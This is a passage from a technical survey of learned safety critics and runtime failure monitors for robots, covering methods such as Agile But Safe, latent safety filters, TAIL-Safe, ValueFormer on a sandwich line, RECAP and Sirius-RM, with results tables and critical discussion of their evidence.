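*Agile But Safe* (ABS; He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used a related value to let a four-legged Unitree Go1 run among obstacles at up to 3.1 m/s. Most earlier legged robots that avoided collisions kept below 1 m/s. ABS has an agile policy that runs toward a goal, a recovery policy that follows velocity commands, and a value network that determines which policy controls the robot. A fourth network converts depth images into the distances to the nearest obstacles along 11 horizontal rays. All four networks learn in simulation.

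ABS uses a reach-avoid value, which covers both arriving at the goal and not hitting anything on the way. Its sign is the reverse of the one above, so negative is good:

V(s) = max( c(s), min( g(s), V(s′) ) )

Here c(s) is 1 in a collision and −1 otherwise, and g(s) is negative within half a meter of the goal and positive farther away. The value is negative only if the robot reaches the goal without colliding on the way.

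The equation contains no choice of action, because the next state s′ is wherever the agile policy takes the robot. The value therefore predicts whether that policy will fail, as SQRL's critic does, and not whether failure can still be avoided. He and colleagues preferred this formulation because it is simpler and more stable to train. They ran the finished agile policy for 200,000 simulated episodes and fitted the value network to the recordings, using a discount of 0.999999, which hardly distorts the result.

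When the value is below −0.05, the agile policy runs the robot. Otherwise, the system searches for a new velocity (forward, sideways and turning) that brings the robot as close to the goal as possible over the next 0.05 seconds while keeping the value below −0.05. The recovery policy then tries to reach that velocity as fast as it can. The search uses the value network's gradient and takes at most five steps, which is quick enough to run on the robot. Recovery RL's critic also triggers the takeover and shapes the recovery policy during training, but ABS also uses its critic to choose the velocity during the recovery itself.

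In the main simulated test, the robot had to get past eight obstacles in a 5.5 by 4 meter area, which was more crowded than most of its training scenes. The results below average three trained copies of each controller, tested on 10,000 random episodes. The last controller is a single policy trained with a collision penalty and no separate monitor.

| Controller | Success | Collision | Timeout | Average speed when successful |
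|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | 79.1% | 5.7% | 15.2% | 2.08 m/s |
| Agile policy alone | 77.3% | 21.7% | 1.0% | 2.39 m/s |
| Policy with collision penalty | 77.4% | 9.1% | 13.5% | 1.41 m/s |

The value network and recovery policy prevented about three-quarters of the collisions and slowed the robot only slightly, but they hardly raised the success rate. Collisions fell by 16 percentage points and timeouts rose by 14, so in most of the episodes where ABS prevented a collision, the robot got stuck instead. He et al. attribute the timeouts to dense obstacles that trap the robot in a dead end.

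The results barely changed for thresholds between −0.001 and −0.1. The way collisions were labeled for training mattered far more. A collision signal that jumps from −1 to 1 does not indicate beforehand that a crash is near, so He and colleagues raised the signal gradually over the last ten steps before each collision. Without this change, the collision rate was 14.7%.

On the physical robot, ABS succeeded in 9 or 10 of 10 runs at each of three sites: a dim corridor, a furnished hall and a playground. The robot collided once in the corridor because the ray network missed an object in poor light. The value network could not correct this error because it relies on the same rays. The value network learned only from stationary obstacles. The robot still dodged people and a moving stroller, but an object that moves faster than the robot can under its recovery policy can still hit it.

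### Latent safety filters: learning the margin from images

ABS works because engineers can define a collision and measure distances to obstacles. For many household failures, nobody knows how to write a formula for the margin. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy give the example of a robot arm lifting an open bag of Skittles. A person can easily see that candy has spilled, but a formula for how close the soft bag is to spilling would need the position of every piece.

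Their latent safety filter learns everything it needs from recorded images and actions:

1. A world model learns to compress each camera image into a list of numbers, the latent state z, and to predict the next latent state from the current one and an action.
2. People label images as failed or acceptable, and a classifier learns to output a negative number for failed latent states and a positive one for the rest. This output serves as the margin l.
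3. A critic and a safety policy learn from the discounted equation above, using the world model's predictions as their practice environment. Each practice run starts from a recorded image.
4. At run time, the world model predicts the result of the proposed action. If the critic's value for the predicted state is above a threshold, the robot executes the action. Otherwise the safety policy acts.

A latent safety filter uses its world model both to raise alarms and to produce a fallback safety policy, whereas other monitors use theirs only to raise alarms. Training the safety policy requires no demonstrations of recovery and no spills beyond those already recorded.

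Nakamura and colleagues first tested the filter on a problem with a known solution, in which a simulated car moves at a fixed speed and can only steer to get around a round obstacle. The critic used images and the car's heading to classify whether failure was still avoidable, and did so almost as well as a critic trained on the car's exact position (F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 0.984 and 0.987). The safety policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of the 250 starting points where a perfect controller would succeed, compared with 246 for the version with exact positions.

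A simulated arm then had to pick up a green block that stood between two red ones. It could touch and tilt the red blocks but not topple them. In one recorded failure of 28 steps, the classifier flagged only the last image, in which the blocks had fallen. The critic's value turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, so the reachability calculation added 14 steps of warning.

The same experiment includes the most direct comparison available between the two kinds of critic. The SQRL-style critic used the same world model and classifier and followed a risk-minimizing policy instead of the task policy. The main remaining difference was whether the critic learned a discounted risk or a smallest margin. Each row covers 50 starting positions.

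| Filter | Success | Toppled a block | Didn't finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL-style, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL-style, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The latent filter outperformed SQRL, although blocks toppled in only four fewer episodes than with the better SQRL setting. The results show more clearly that SQRL is sensitive to its threshold, which matches earlier experience with safety critics. Nakamura and colleagues report only one threshold for the latent filter, so the table does not show how sensitive it is. The latent filter also still failed in ten of 50 episodes.

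For the hardware test, a Franka arm collected 1,300 recordings with the Skittles bag: 1,000 of random motion, 150 of careful lifts and 150 of spills. The researchers then deliberately trained an unsafe imitation policy. Its demonstrators lifted the bag by the closed end, with the opening sealed on the inside so that nothing fell out. The policy therefore learned a grasp that spills candy from an ordinary open bag. Without the filter, it spilled candy in 11 of the 15 runs in which it grasped the bag. With the filter, it spilled candy 4 times, and in 3 of those only one piece fell out. A second policy, trained on good demonstrations, did equally well with and without the filter.

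### When the world model imagines safety

The same filter worked with Skittles bags of other colors and with a black cloth on the table. It failed with bags of M&M's, which are stiffer. Both the classic and the peanut variety spilled, although the filter had started to intervene with the classic one. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the image encoder recognized the new bags as similar objects, while the part of the world model that predicts motion had learned only how Skittles bags move.

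In unfamiliar situations, the filter can be too cautious or too permissive. When the researchers trained the simulated car's world model without any right turns, the filter treated failure as unavoidable in states where only a right turn could save the car. Being too permissive is more dangerous. A world model trained on no spills from a certain motion has little basis for predicting one. The equation makes this worse because it takes the maximum over actions. If the world model wrongly predicts that even one action leads to safety, the critic takes its value from that action, and the safety policy learns to choose it.

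Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, fix this by treating high uncertainty as failure. They measure how much the model's predictions disagree for a given latent state and action. If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, they assign the transition a fixed negative margin, whatever the predicted image looks like. During operation, the filter intervenes if the disagreement about the proposed action is too high or the value of the predicted next state is too low.

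SEVI also hands over control when its critic is uncertain, but it checks only the current step. The filter by Seo and colleagues applies the uncertainty penalty while training the critic, so low values spread backward from uncertain transitions to earlier states, as they do from spills. The robot can then avoid an uncertain transition while it still has a familiar option.

Unfamiliar conditions are often harmless, so a filter that penalizes disagreement among predictions might stop the robot for no reason. This could happen with new bag colors, which the original filter handled. Penalizing disagreement also doesn't help when the predictions agree but are all wrong.

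### Using the critic to correct actions

A filter that switches between two policies can prevent failures but leave the task unfinished, as ABS's timeouts suggest. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) found the same with the Skittles bag in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*. They tested an imitation policy that had learned both safe and unsafe grasps, with 20 trials from each of three starting positions. Without a filter, the policy spilled candy in 62% of trials and lifted the bag safely in 38%. A switching filter eliminated the spills, but the robot stalled in 62% of trials and the success rate stayed at 38%.

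Their alternative, LatentCBF, looks for a small correction to the proposed action. It borrows its rule from control barrier functions, which limit how fast a robot may approach danger. An action a is acceptable in latent state z if

Q(z, a) − ε ≥ α · ( V(z) − ε )

where Q(z, a) is the safety value after taking a, ε is the threshold, and α is a number between 0 and 1. With α = 0.9, one action may use up at most 10% of the remaining margin. The filter therefore starts to correct the robot well before the last moment. It samples thousands of actions, keeps those that satisfy the rule, and executes the one closest to the policy's proposal.

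This demands more from the critic than an alarm does, because it has to rank many similar actions correctly. The researchers found two reasons why existing latent critics can't do this. The first is that the output of the failure classifier, called the margin, jumps from one extreme to the other at the moment of failure. The critic's value jumps too, so nearly all actions look equally safe until it is almost too late. The paper proves an upper bound on the steepness of the value that is proportional to the steepness of the margin. This shows that a smooth margin is enough for a smooth value under certain conditions, but not that it is necessary. In a simulated driving task, penalizing steep slopes during training cut the largest single-step jump in the margin by 86%, with no additional labels.

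The other problem is the critic's training data. The safety policy generates these data, and a policy trained only for safety may never grasp the bag. The data then include few of the actions that a task policy proposes, which the critic has to evaluate during deployment. LatentCBF fills half of the training data with runs of a task policy inside the world model. Without these runs, the robot moved erratically and spilled candy in 20% of trials when it attempted an unsafe diagonal lift.

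With both changes, LatentCBF spilled nothing in the 60 trials and raised the success rate from 38% to 80%. All remaining stalls came from one starting position, where the corrections sometimes pushed the robot into situations the imitation policy had not learned to handle. With only 60 trials, the true spill rate could still be as high as about 5%. The method is also less general than the original filter, because the critic now trains on a particular task policy.

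### TAIL-Safe: practicing failure in a digital twin

*TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) uses a digital twin instead of a learned world model. The twin is a three-dimensional copy of the workspace that can render realistic camera images. Taking 100 photographs of the workspace and reconstructing the twin from them takes about 20 minutes. Ahmed and Begum then run the imitation policy in the twin about 500 times per task, shifting and rotating objects and adding noise to the policy. About 40% of these runs fail, which provides failure data without requiring a physical robot to fail.

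The margin combines three scores, which measure whether the target object is in view, whether the image resembles the demonstrations, and whether the gripper is well placed for a grasp. The gripper has to block the camera's view to grasp anything, so the importance of each score changes during the task. A small network therefore learns how to weight them at each stage. With equal weights, the monitor classified every successful run as unsafe.

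The critic then learns the smallest margin that lies ahead:

Q(s, a) = min( h(s, a), γ · Q(s′, π(s′)) )

where h is the combined margin and π is the imitation policy. As in ABS, the value describes what this policy will do and not the best that the robot could do. If Q is negative, TAIL-Safe changes the action slightly in the direction that raises Q fastest and repeats this up to ten times, until Q is no longer negative.

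This only works if Q has a usable slope. Ahmed and Begum therefore add a training term that makes Q decrease in every direction away from a successful action, and they limit how steep the network can be. In one of their comparisons, a barrier-style classifier trained on the same data detected unsafe states with an AUROC of 0.987, but its slope was almost flat in 97.4% of the unsafe region, so it gave little indication of which action would be safer. Following that slope produced a safe action only 6.9% of the time, compared with 100% for TAIL-Safe, as judged by a reference Q-function.

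The same comparison included a warning signal based on disagreement among the actions of five copies of the imitation policy. Its AUROC was 0.525, close to guessing, because the copies tended to output the same wrong action. These were policies, not world models, but the result is a reason to be cautious about using disagreement to measure danger.

On a physical Franka arm, TAIL-Safe succeeded in all 50 runs of a candy-picking task and all 50 of a pick-and-place task. The unassisted policy, also given 50 runs per task, succeeded in 25% and 20%. (25% of 50 is not a whole number, so one of the paper's figures must be slightly off.) The test shifted objects by up to 5 cm and rotated them by up to 30 degrees, the same ranges the critic was trained on. The critic's predictions become unreliable beyond those ranges. The twin also doesn't simulate contact forces, and it predicted success for 8%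 of the grasps that failed in reality.

### Safety rules given in words

Each of these critics learns a single definition of failure, so a new rule requires retraining. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) train one critic that receives the rule as text, such as "avoid the milk box." The critic also receives the positions of the robot's joints and gripper, and its image and text input comes through the part of a vision-language-action model that processes both.

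In simulation, the critic did respond to the rule. In a pick-and-place task with two objects in the way, the robot touched the permitted object in 74% of the runs that steered toward it and the forbidden object in 26%. With unfamiliar objects, the rate for the forbidden object rose to 52%. But the filter was unreliable. In the main version of this task, it reduced collisions with forbidden objects from 76% of episodes to 46%, while task success fell from 100% to 40%. The collision rate was also 46% when the critic received exact object positions instead of images, so poor vision can't be the main explanation. In a table-wiping task, collisions fell only from 84% to 72%, and the robot wiped 6% of the dirt instead of 62%.

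The critic did best when the rule specified which block to grasp next. The controller always reached for the wrong block first without the filter, but with the filter the robot followed the prescribed order in 80% of episodes with three blocks, and in 82% when two of the blocks had new colors.

Tabbara and colleagues had to use the simulator's exact distances as the margin during training. They had hoped to use a vision-language model to detect from images whether the rule had been broken, which would extend the method to spills and other failures that have no simple formula. But of the eleven models they tested, the most accurate overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, detected 56% of failures, and several others classified almost every image as safe.

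### Which guarantees survive

If the safety value and the model of the robot's motion are both exact, the guarantee follows by induction. When V(s) is at least zero, the current margin is at least zero, and some action leads to a next state whose value is also at least zero. The same reasoning applies at that next state and at each later state reached this way, so a filter that always takes such an action when necessary prevents the robot from ever failing.

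A neural network breaks this chain at several points. It satisfies the equation only approximately, and only in states like those in its training data. The safety policy only approximates the best action. In a latent filter, the world model and the failure classifier add their own errors. Nakamura and colleagues say that even a perfect solution would protect the robot only within the world as the model represents it, and that their actual system has no formal guarantee. LatentCBF has none either. Ahmed and Begum likewise call their result an "empirical safe set." They do prove that each correction changes the action by a fixed amount and raises the network's Q value as long as the slope isn't zero, but the proof doesn't extend to the robot itself.

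Engineers can recover part of the guarantee if they know the equations of motion. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024) cites methods that use these equations to formally verify a learned barrier function. Without the equations, nobody can check every state. The paper's own method monitors the barrier function while the system runs and warns if its value falls faster than the theory allows. The states that caused warnings become new training data for both the policy and the barrier function, and the cycle repeats until the monitor finds no more violations. This is evidence of safety but not proof, because a later run may reach a state that no earlier run did.

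A similar check should be possible for a latent safety filter. If the value and the safety policy were exact, and the robot moved as predicted, the value would never fall while the safety policy was in control. A fall would therefore reveal an error in the critic, the policy or the world model, perhaps before any candy reached the table, but it would not provide a better action.

Conformal calibration still applies, and engineers could use complete runs of the unfiltered policy to bound needless interventions or missed failures. They would have to measure separately whether the safety policy can rescue the robot after the filter intervenes.

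## A value function running beside an imitation policy: ValueFormer on a sandwich line

At Chef Robotics, a company that makes food-preparation robots, two robot arms build a sandwich from six bins of ingredients. A VLA called π0.5 controls the arms, which place a bottom bun, patty, cheese, tomato, lettuce and top bun in that order. Like other imitation-trained policies, it gives no warning when it makes a mistake, such as reaching for a second patty. A safety critic wouldn't catch this, because an extra patty breaks no physical constraint. *ValueFormer* (Sa, Stulov and Bhageria, 2026) describes a critic that scores progress on the task twice a second and warns an operator when a mistake begins.

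The arrangement closely resembles actor-critic learning, in that a value function scores the policy's work using the same cameras, and those scores later help to retrain the policy. The difference is that the policy was trained first. *Building a General-Purpose Physical AI System for Food Manipulation (Part 4)* (Chef Robotics, 2026) explains that training both together would take either a huge amount of practice on real robots or a simulator that handles soft, irregular food accurately, which nobody has yet. Practice on a live station would also be slow, waste food and be unsafe to leave unattended.

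### Labeling a failed run

The easiest label to collect for a run is one bit at the end, success or failure. But a sandwich takes about a minute to make, and the bit doesn't show when the run went wrong. It also gives no value for earlier frames, so it can't be used to calculate whether a particular action made things better or worse.

The standard method labels each frame of a successful run with a discounted value that rises to 1 at the end, and each frame of a failed run with 0. If the robot places four ingredients correctly and then fumbles the lettuce, the first two-thirds of the run look like a successful run, but every frame is labeled 0. Training the network on nearly identical images with different labels makes it predict values in between, so it scores successful runs too low. Chef Robotics reports that predictions on successful runs started to oscillate near zero.

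Sa and colleagues use a "success-then-decay" label instead. If a run has N samples, numbered from k = 0 to N − 1, the label for a successful run is

v(k) = γ^(N − 1 − k)

A failed run gets the same labels up to sample k_fail, where the failing stage begins. After that, its value decays:

v(k) = v(k_fail) · γ^(k − k_fail)

A person only has to record which stage failed. The formula treats all stages as equally long, so k_fail is N times the fraction of stages completed, rounded down.

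A typical run lasts 73 seconds, which gives 146 samples at two per second. With γ = 0.99, the first label is 0.99¹⁴⁵, or about 0.23. If the run fails after four of the six stages, k_fail is 97 and the label peaks at 0.99⁴⁸, or about 0.62. It then decays over the remaining 48 samples to about 0.38. A run that fails on the first ingredient starts at 0.23 and ends at about 0.05, so the final value still reflects how much of the sandwich the robot completed.

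Sa and colleagues tested the success-then-decay label by training the same network on it and on four alternatives, which all dropped to zero at the failure but differed before it. The network's average error was 0.024 with success-then-decay and between 0.047 and 0.058 with the others. Each network was scored against its own labels, which weakens this evidence, because a smooth curve is easier to fit than one with a sudden drop, whether or not it is more useful. The success-then-decay critic also had the smallest gap between its average scores for successful and failed runs, 0.14 compared with 0.25 to 0.31. The comparison left out the label that is 0 throughout a failed run, so the main argument against that label rests on Chef Robotics' informal report.

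The all-zero label is easier to justify than the argument suggests, because with enough runs of a single policy, a network that averages the conflicting labels learns the true value function. If half of all runs fail, an ordinary first frame should score about half of 0.23. The success-then-decay label gives that frame 0.23 whatever happens later, so its score measures progress rather than the chance of success and can't warn of a failure that has no visible sign yet. Chef Robotics' data would have given a poor estimate of the policy's chance of success anyway, because 1,249 of the 1,427 training runs were successful human demonstrations and only 178 came from the policy.

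A progress score may also depend too much on time. On a successful run, the label depends only on how many samples remain, and the critic receives time as an input, so it could fit much of the curve from elapsed time alone. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, found a related problem when they tested 27 learned evaluators on videos of real robots. The frame-by-frame scores tracked how much of the execution had passed more closely than they tracked the state of the task. One remedy their survey describes is to use labels that fall after a setback, as Chef Robotics' do.

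### A smooth value and a sharp mistake signal

The smooth value makes a poor alarm. In the example above, the failed run ends at 0.38, but a healthy run has the same value about 25 seconds in, so no single threshold could flag the failed run without also flagging the healthy one. The value also falls by only 1% per sample after a mistake, which is easy to miss.

ValueFormer has a second output, separate from its progress value, for detecting mistakes. Its target is 0 during a mistake and 1 the rest of the time, and the operator sees the failure probability, which is 1 minus the output. The targets come from marked intervals within a run, so a successful run can also contain examples of mistakes, such as a missed grasp that the robot retries. In one demonstration, someone disturbed the lettuce and the robot skipped it. The failure probability rose from 0.18 to 1.00, while the progress value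 barely moved from 0.69. Sa and colleagues first tried to get both signals from one output, but none of the discounts they tested worked.

The risk of failure can even rise as a robot makes progress. *FIERCE* (Tan, Tu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot pushing a misaligned connector toward a socket. The connector gets closer but becomes more likely to jam. Pulling back to realign it loses progress but makes success more likely. The evaluator in *FIERCE* also has separate outputs for progress and failure, but it is used only to train a small policy and is removed before deployment.

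ValueFormer bases both outputs on the last eight seconds, or 16 samples. A single image often isn't enough, because arms leave the picture and grippers open and close during normal work too. For each sample, a pretrained image network processes three camera views and three close-up crops. A missed grasp shows up in a wrist camera's crop several seconds before its consequences are visible from above. A small transformer combines the network's outputs with the arms' joint positions.

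The transformer uses a causal mask, so each sample can draw on earlier samples but not later ones. Without the mask, the critic could learn during training to recognize a bad grasp from the patty being dropped two seconds later, information that isn't yet available on a live robot. The window length is a compromise. An earlier version used 16 seconds, but the longer history made it harder to tell when a mistake began.

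### Turning takeovers into labels

Marking mistakes by hand took about a minute per failed run, which was manageable for 88 runs but wouldn't be for a fleet of robots. Chef Robotics already had another source of labels, because its operators take control when a run goes wrong and the station records the time of each takeover. A set of 134 runs contained 333 takeovers, each showing roughly when an error began and when it was fixed. Sirius-RM, another monitor, also learns from takeovers, but uses them to train a failure classifier.

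An operator needs time to notice a mistake and react, so Sa and colleagues start the mistake label 1.5 seconds before the takeover. If an operator takes over 40 seconds into a run and hands back control at 50 seconds, the label covers 38.5 to 43 seconds. The mistake output is not trained on the period from 35 to 38.5 seconds, because nobody knows whether the run had already gone wrong by then.

The smooth label dips around the same takeover. It starts to fall at 35 seconds, reaches a fifth of its normal value at 38.5, stays there until 45 and is back to normal at 50. These labels also have less weight in training from 38.5 seconds until the handback, because the operator, not the policy, takes most of the actions in that period.

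The 1.5-second shift is the same for every takeover, but an operator who was looking at another robot might take much longer to react, and the label would then start well after the mistake.

### How well it detects mistakes

To measure the benefit of takeover labels, Sa and colleagues trained one critic on hand-marked mistakes alone and another on both kinds of label. They tested both on 24 runs held out from training. Average precision, the first measure below, summarizes the share of flagged frames that are real mistakes across different thresholds. The last two rows use a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of normal frames.

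| Measure | Hand-marked only | With takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| AUROC per frame | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Mistakes flagged before the operator took over | 35% | 95% |
| Median warning before the takeover | 1.2 s | 2.4 s |

All 48 critics that used takeovers beat all six that didn't, across different settings. But the test labels also came from takeovers, so the first two rows measure agreement with the operators' decisions rather than with an independent definition of failure. This favors the critic that learned from the same kind of label. The warning time is more trustworthy because Sa and colleagues measured it from the recorded moment of takeover. The predictions still lag the true start of the failure by several seconds, though they usually come before the operator takes over.

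A 5% error rate per frame is also high for an alarm, since at two frames per second it means about six false flags per minute of normal work. Sa and colleagues counted a warning only if the score stayed high over consecutive frames, which should remove some of these, but they don't report how many good sandwiches would still trigger a warning. Conformal calibration on whole successful runs, as described earlier, would bound that figure. Sa and colleagues also tested only one task at one station. They didn't compare ValueFormer with any other failure detector, so it isn't clear whether a simpler monitor would have done as well.

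The alarm shows the operator a warning but doesn't stop the robot. Chef Robotics says the monitor needs more tuning before it can pause the robot by itself. A missed or late warning therefore leaves the operator no worse off than without the monitor.

The critic can also interfere with the robot because it shares a graphics processor with the policy. The policy alone took about 59 milliseconds to compute its next actions. With the critic running, one in ten of these computations took more than 100 milliseconds, which is about the limit before the arms' motion stutters. Processing all six images together at lower numerical precision cut the critic's time per update from 266 to about 52 milliseconds and barely changed its accuracy.

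### Using the critic to retrain the policy

Sa and colleagues also used the critic to decide which recorded frames the policy should learn from. All versions of the retrained policy used the same data and gave the operators' corrections nine times the normal weight. They differed only in how they weighted the policy's own actions in runs with a takeover. The control version left those weights at 1. A second version removed the frames in which the critic detected a mistake, about one in ten.

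The third version weighted each frame by exp(A/0.3), limited to between 0.1 and 9, where the advantage A is the change in the critic's progress value over the next 50 frames. Suppose the critic matches its labels, the camera records 30 frames per second, and the value is 0.6. If the run is going well, the value rises by about 0.02 and the weight is 1.07. At the start of the dip before a takeover, the value falls by about 0.22 and the weight is 0.49. The policy therefore learns less from the actions that led to the takeover.

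Each policy made 20 sandwiches, in ten pairs. Nobody tidied the station between the two sandwiches in a pair, which made the second harder because making the first had often pushed the ingredients around.

| Policy | Completed | Badly failed steps (of 120) | Picked an ingredient twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no takeover data | 13 of 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Retrained without the critic | 14 of 20 | 7 | 4 |
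| Retrained, detected mistakes removed | 17 of 20 | 2 | 0 |
| Retrained, weighted by advantage | 17 of 20 | 2 | 0 |

The critic raised the completion rate from 70% to 85%, a difference of only three sandwiches. If the policies were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 45% of the time. Each policy also had its own test session, so differences in ingredient layout may have affected the results. Sa and colleagues call the disappearance of double picks the clearest sign that the critic helped. However, the original policy made no double picks either, so the critic may have corrected a problem that retraining on takeovers had introduced.

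### RECAP: a critic that labels actions for training

Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0.5, uses a critic in a larger training loop called RECAP. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) train the critic to predict how many steps remain until the task succeeds. They scale the result to between −1 and 0, where 0 means finished. Failed runs get a large penalty, which puts all their frames near −1.

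RECAP then estimates the advantage of each recorded action from the critic's predictions and compares it with a threshold for the task. The policy receives the result as extra text, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative," and learns to reproduce both kinds of action. On the robot, the text is always "Advantage: positive," so the policy produces the kind of action that the critic rated well without needing the critic itself.

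Corrections by human operators always count as positive, on the assumption that experts correct mistakes well. For its mistake output, ValueFormer instead uses a human takeover as evidence that the policy's actions just before it were bad.

Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. On espresso and the most varied laundry task, adding data from the robot's own attempts more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. In a narrower test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position where the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, it succeeded 97% of the time without human corrections.

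These results complicate the argument about labels, because RECAP gives low values to every frame of a failed run, including the ones before anything went wrong. It may work anyway partly because the critic first trains on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. The critic also outputs probabilities for 201 possible values instead of a single number, so it can give an ambiguous frame some probability of success and some of failure. And RECAP needs only the difference between nearby values, so if the critic scores a whole stretch of a run too low by the same amount, the error cancels out, which it would not do for an alarm with a fixed threshold.

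### Learning While Deploying: a critic for a fleet

In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one policy on 16 two-armed robots that restocked shelves, brewed tea, mixed cocktails and did five other tasks. The robots sent their experience to a central computer, which updated the policy and sent it back. The critic ran only on the central computer, so it couldn't raise an alarm on a robot.

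This critic learns by temporal differences, which is another way to avoid the labeling problem. The only reward is 1 for a successful finish, and a frame's target depends on the estimated value of what comes next, not directly on how its own run ended. If the robot brews tea correctly for two minutes and then spills it, the early frames can still get high values because other runs passed through similar states and succeeded.

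The critic scores each state together with a proposed action chunk. A second network predicts the range of scores that recorded actions received in a given state. The training target uses a quantile of that range instead of the average, so a rare but repeatable success can raise the target. When the range is wide, the system uses a lower quantile to avoid being too optimistic. Replacing this method with a single-number estimate lowered the average score on the four longest tasks from 0.91 to 0.78.

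The final policy averaged 0.95 over all eight tasks, compared with 0.76 for a policy trained only on demonstrations and 0.85 for the researchers' own version of RECAP. The long tasks gave partial credit for completed steps, so 0.95 isn't a pure success rate. To show that the critic tracks progress, the paper plots the critic's values for one successful and one failed attempt at making tea. The value mostly rose during the successful attempt and stayed lower during the failed one, but two examples can't establish how often an alarm based on it would be right. Wang, Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't explicitly model safety during execution.

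### Discounted liveness: when a timeout isn't a failure

Many recorded failures are just runs that reached a time limit. The robot may have been about to succeed, but a value function that treats every timeout as a failure will underrate the policy. Wang, Bowden and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation*, address this with an equation similar to the one behind latent safety filters. In control theory, safety means never reaching a bad state, while liveness means eventually reaching a good one. Their value is:

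V(s) = (1 − γ) + γ · min( l(s), V(s′) )

At first, l(s) is −1 if the task is complete and 1 otherwise, so low values are good. A state k steps before completion has a value of 1 − 2γᵏ. With γ = 0.99, a state 50 steps from completion has a value of about −0.21, and a state that never leads to completion has a value of 1.

The method first computes these values from successful runs only, then uses the results as a new l(s) and repeats the calculation on all runs. If a run timed out just after the robot grasped a bowl, and successful runs contain similar grasps, the grasp now gets a good value. The minimum in the equation passes that value back to earlier frames. Because images are never exactly the same, the network has to determine which states are similar enough.

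The researchers tested ValueFormer on recordings of two simulated robot tasks and of a person folding cloth by remote control. On frames that led to success, it was better than all the alternatives, including a RECAP-style critic, at predicting that success was close. On the cloth task it scored more than twice as high as the next best method. But it was generally the worst at recognizing frames from runs that never succeeded, which is what matters most for an alarm. Some failed runs look so much like successful ones that they get good values too.

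One example suggests the value could give early warning. A robot was placing a square nut on a peg, and the value was already close to 1 when it grasped the nut badly, a few steps before the nut slipped out. In another run, a similarly poor grasp corrected itself and the robot succeeded, so an alarm would have been false. Nobody has run this critic live beside a policy.

### Waymo's Critic

Self-driving cars have a similar division of labor. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a Driver, a Simulator and a Critic, all based on the same large model. The Critic evaluates the Driver and identifies areas for improvement. In *Waymo AI*, a personal summary of the post, bengravell writes that only the Driver runs on board, while the Simulator and Critic run "at-scale." If that is right, the Critic grades recorded or simulated drives and can't intervene in a live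 one. bengravell also mentions a separate safety validator for the onboard Driver, which sounds closer to a runtime monitor.

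## Monitors that predict the result of an action: Sirius-RM and ReAP

ValueFormer scores what the cameras have already recorded, so it can react to a bad grasp only once the grasp has begun. Half a second before contact, a gripper about to close around the middle of a cup looks much the same as one about to catch the rim and tip the cup over. The two approaches may differ by a few millimeters, and the gripper often blocks the view. But the policy has already computed its next action chunk by then, so a monitor can predict the result of those actions before the robot carries them out.

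The monitors in this section use two networks. A world model learns to predict the result of an action, and it can train on any recording, whether or not the run succeeded. It predicts a latent state rather than an image, because generating video is slow and most pixels are irrelevant to the outcome. A second network, usually much smaller, scores the predicted result for signs of failure. A Q-function like SQRL's also scores proposed actions, but a single network has to learn both their effects and their dangers from labeled data. Latent safety filters divide the work the same way as these monitors but also compute whether the robot can still avoid failure.

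### Sirius-RM: running the policy ahead of the robot

*Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (Liu, Dass and colleagues, 2023) introduced Sirius-RM, an early monitor of this kind. Its world model, the dynamics model, takes camera images, the robot's own position readings and an action. The policy trains together with the dynamics model and reads the same latent states, so the two can run in a loop for ten steps without the robot. At each step, the policy picks an action for the predicted state and the dynamics model predicts the next state.

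The dynamics model is a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that mixes random numbers into each prediction and can therefore produce many futures from one starting point. Sirius-RM generates 200 of these imagined rollouts and checks them in two ways:

1. The out-of-distribution check measures how far the predicted states lie from the nearest state in the human demonstrations. If the average distance over the futures exceeds a threshold, the robot asks for help.
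2. Otherwise, a failure classifier scores the predicted states, and Sirius-RM averages the scores over the futures. The robot asks for help if at least five of the last ten states count as failures, so a brief spike doesn't trigger a request.

Like part of ValueFormer, the classifier learns from human takeovers. Liu and colleagues label the moments just before a takeover as failures, assuming that the person took over because they expected a failure. The robot therefore doesn't have to actually fail to provide examples of failure. The classifier distinguishes three classes (failure, normal execution and human control). Human control has its own class because those states often look like the failures that led to them, and separating the two made the classifier more accurate.

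During the first round of deployment, a person has to watch the robot the whole time because there are no takeovers to learn from yet. In later rounds, the person watches only when the monitor raises an alarm, and takes over only if it seems necessary. After each round, Sirius-RM retrains the policy, the dynamics model and the classifier on everything recorded so far, so the monitor keeps up with the changing policy. However, Sirius-RM needs a policy trained in its own latent space, so an engineer can't attach it to a finished policy from another source.

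The tests used a Franka arm on two simulated and two real assembly or packing tasks. The main baseline, ThriftyDAgger, signals for help when several copies of the policy disagree or when a learned Q-function predicts high risk. MoMaRT flags images that a network reconstructs poorly, and PATO combines policy disagreement with uncertainty about the future. The table gives success rates in the third round, with human help included.

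| Task | Sirius-RM | ThriftyDAgger | MoMaRT | PATO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nut assembly (simulated) | 100.0% | 88.1% | 70.0% | 87.5% |
| Threading (simulated) | 98.7% | 77.5% | 80.0% | 78.1% |
| Coffee pod packing (real) | 92.5% | 57.5% | not tested | not tested |
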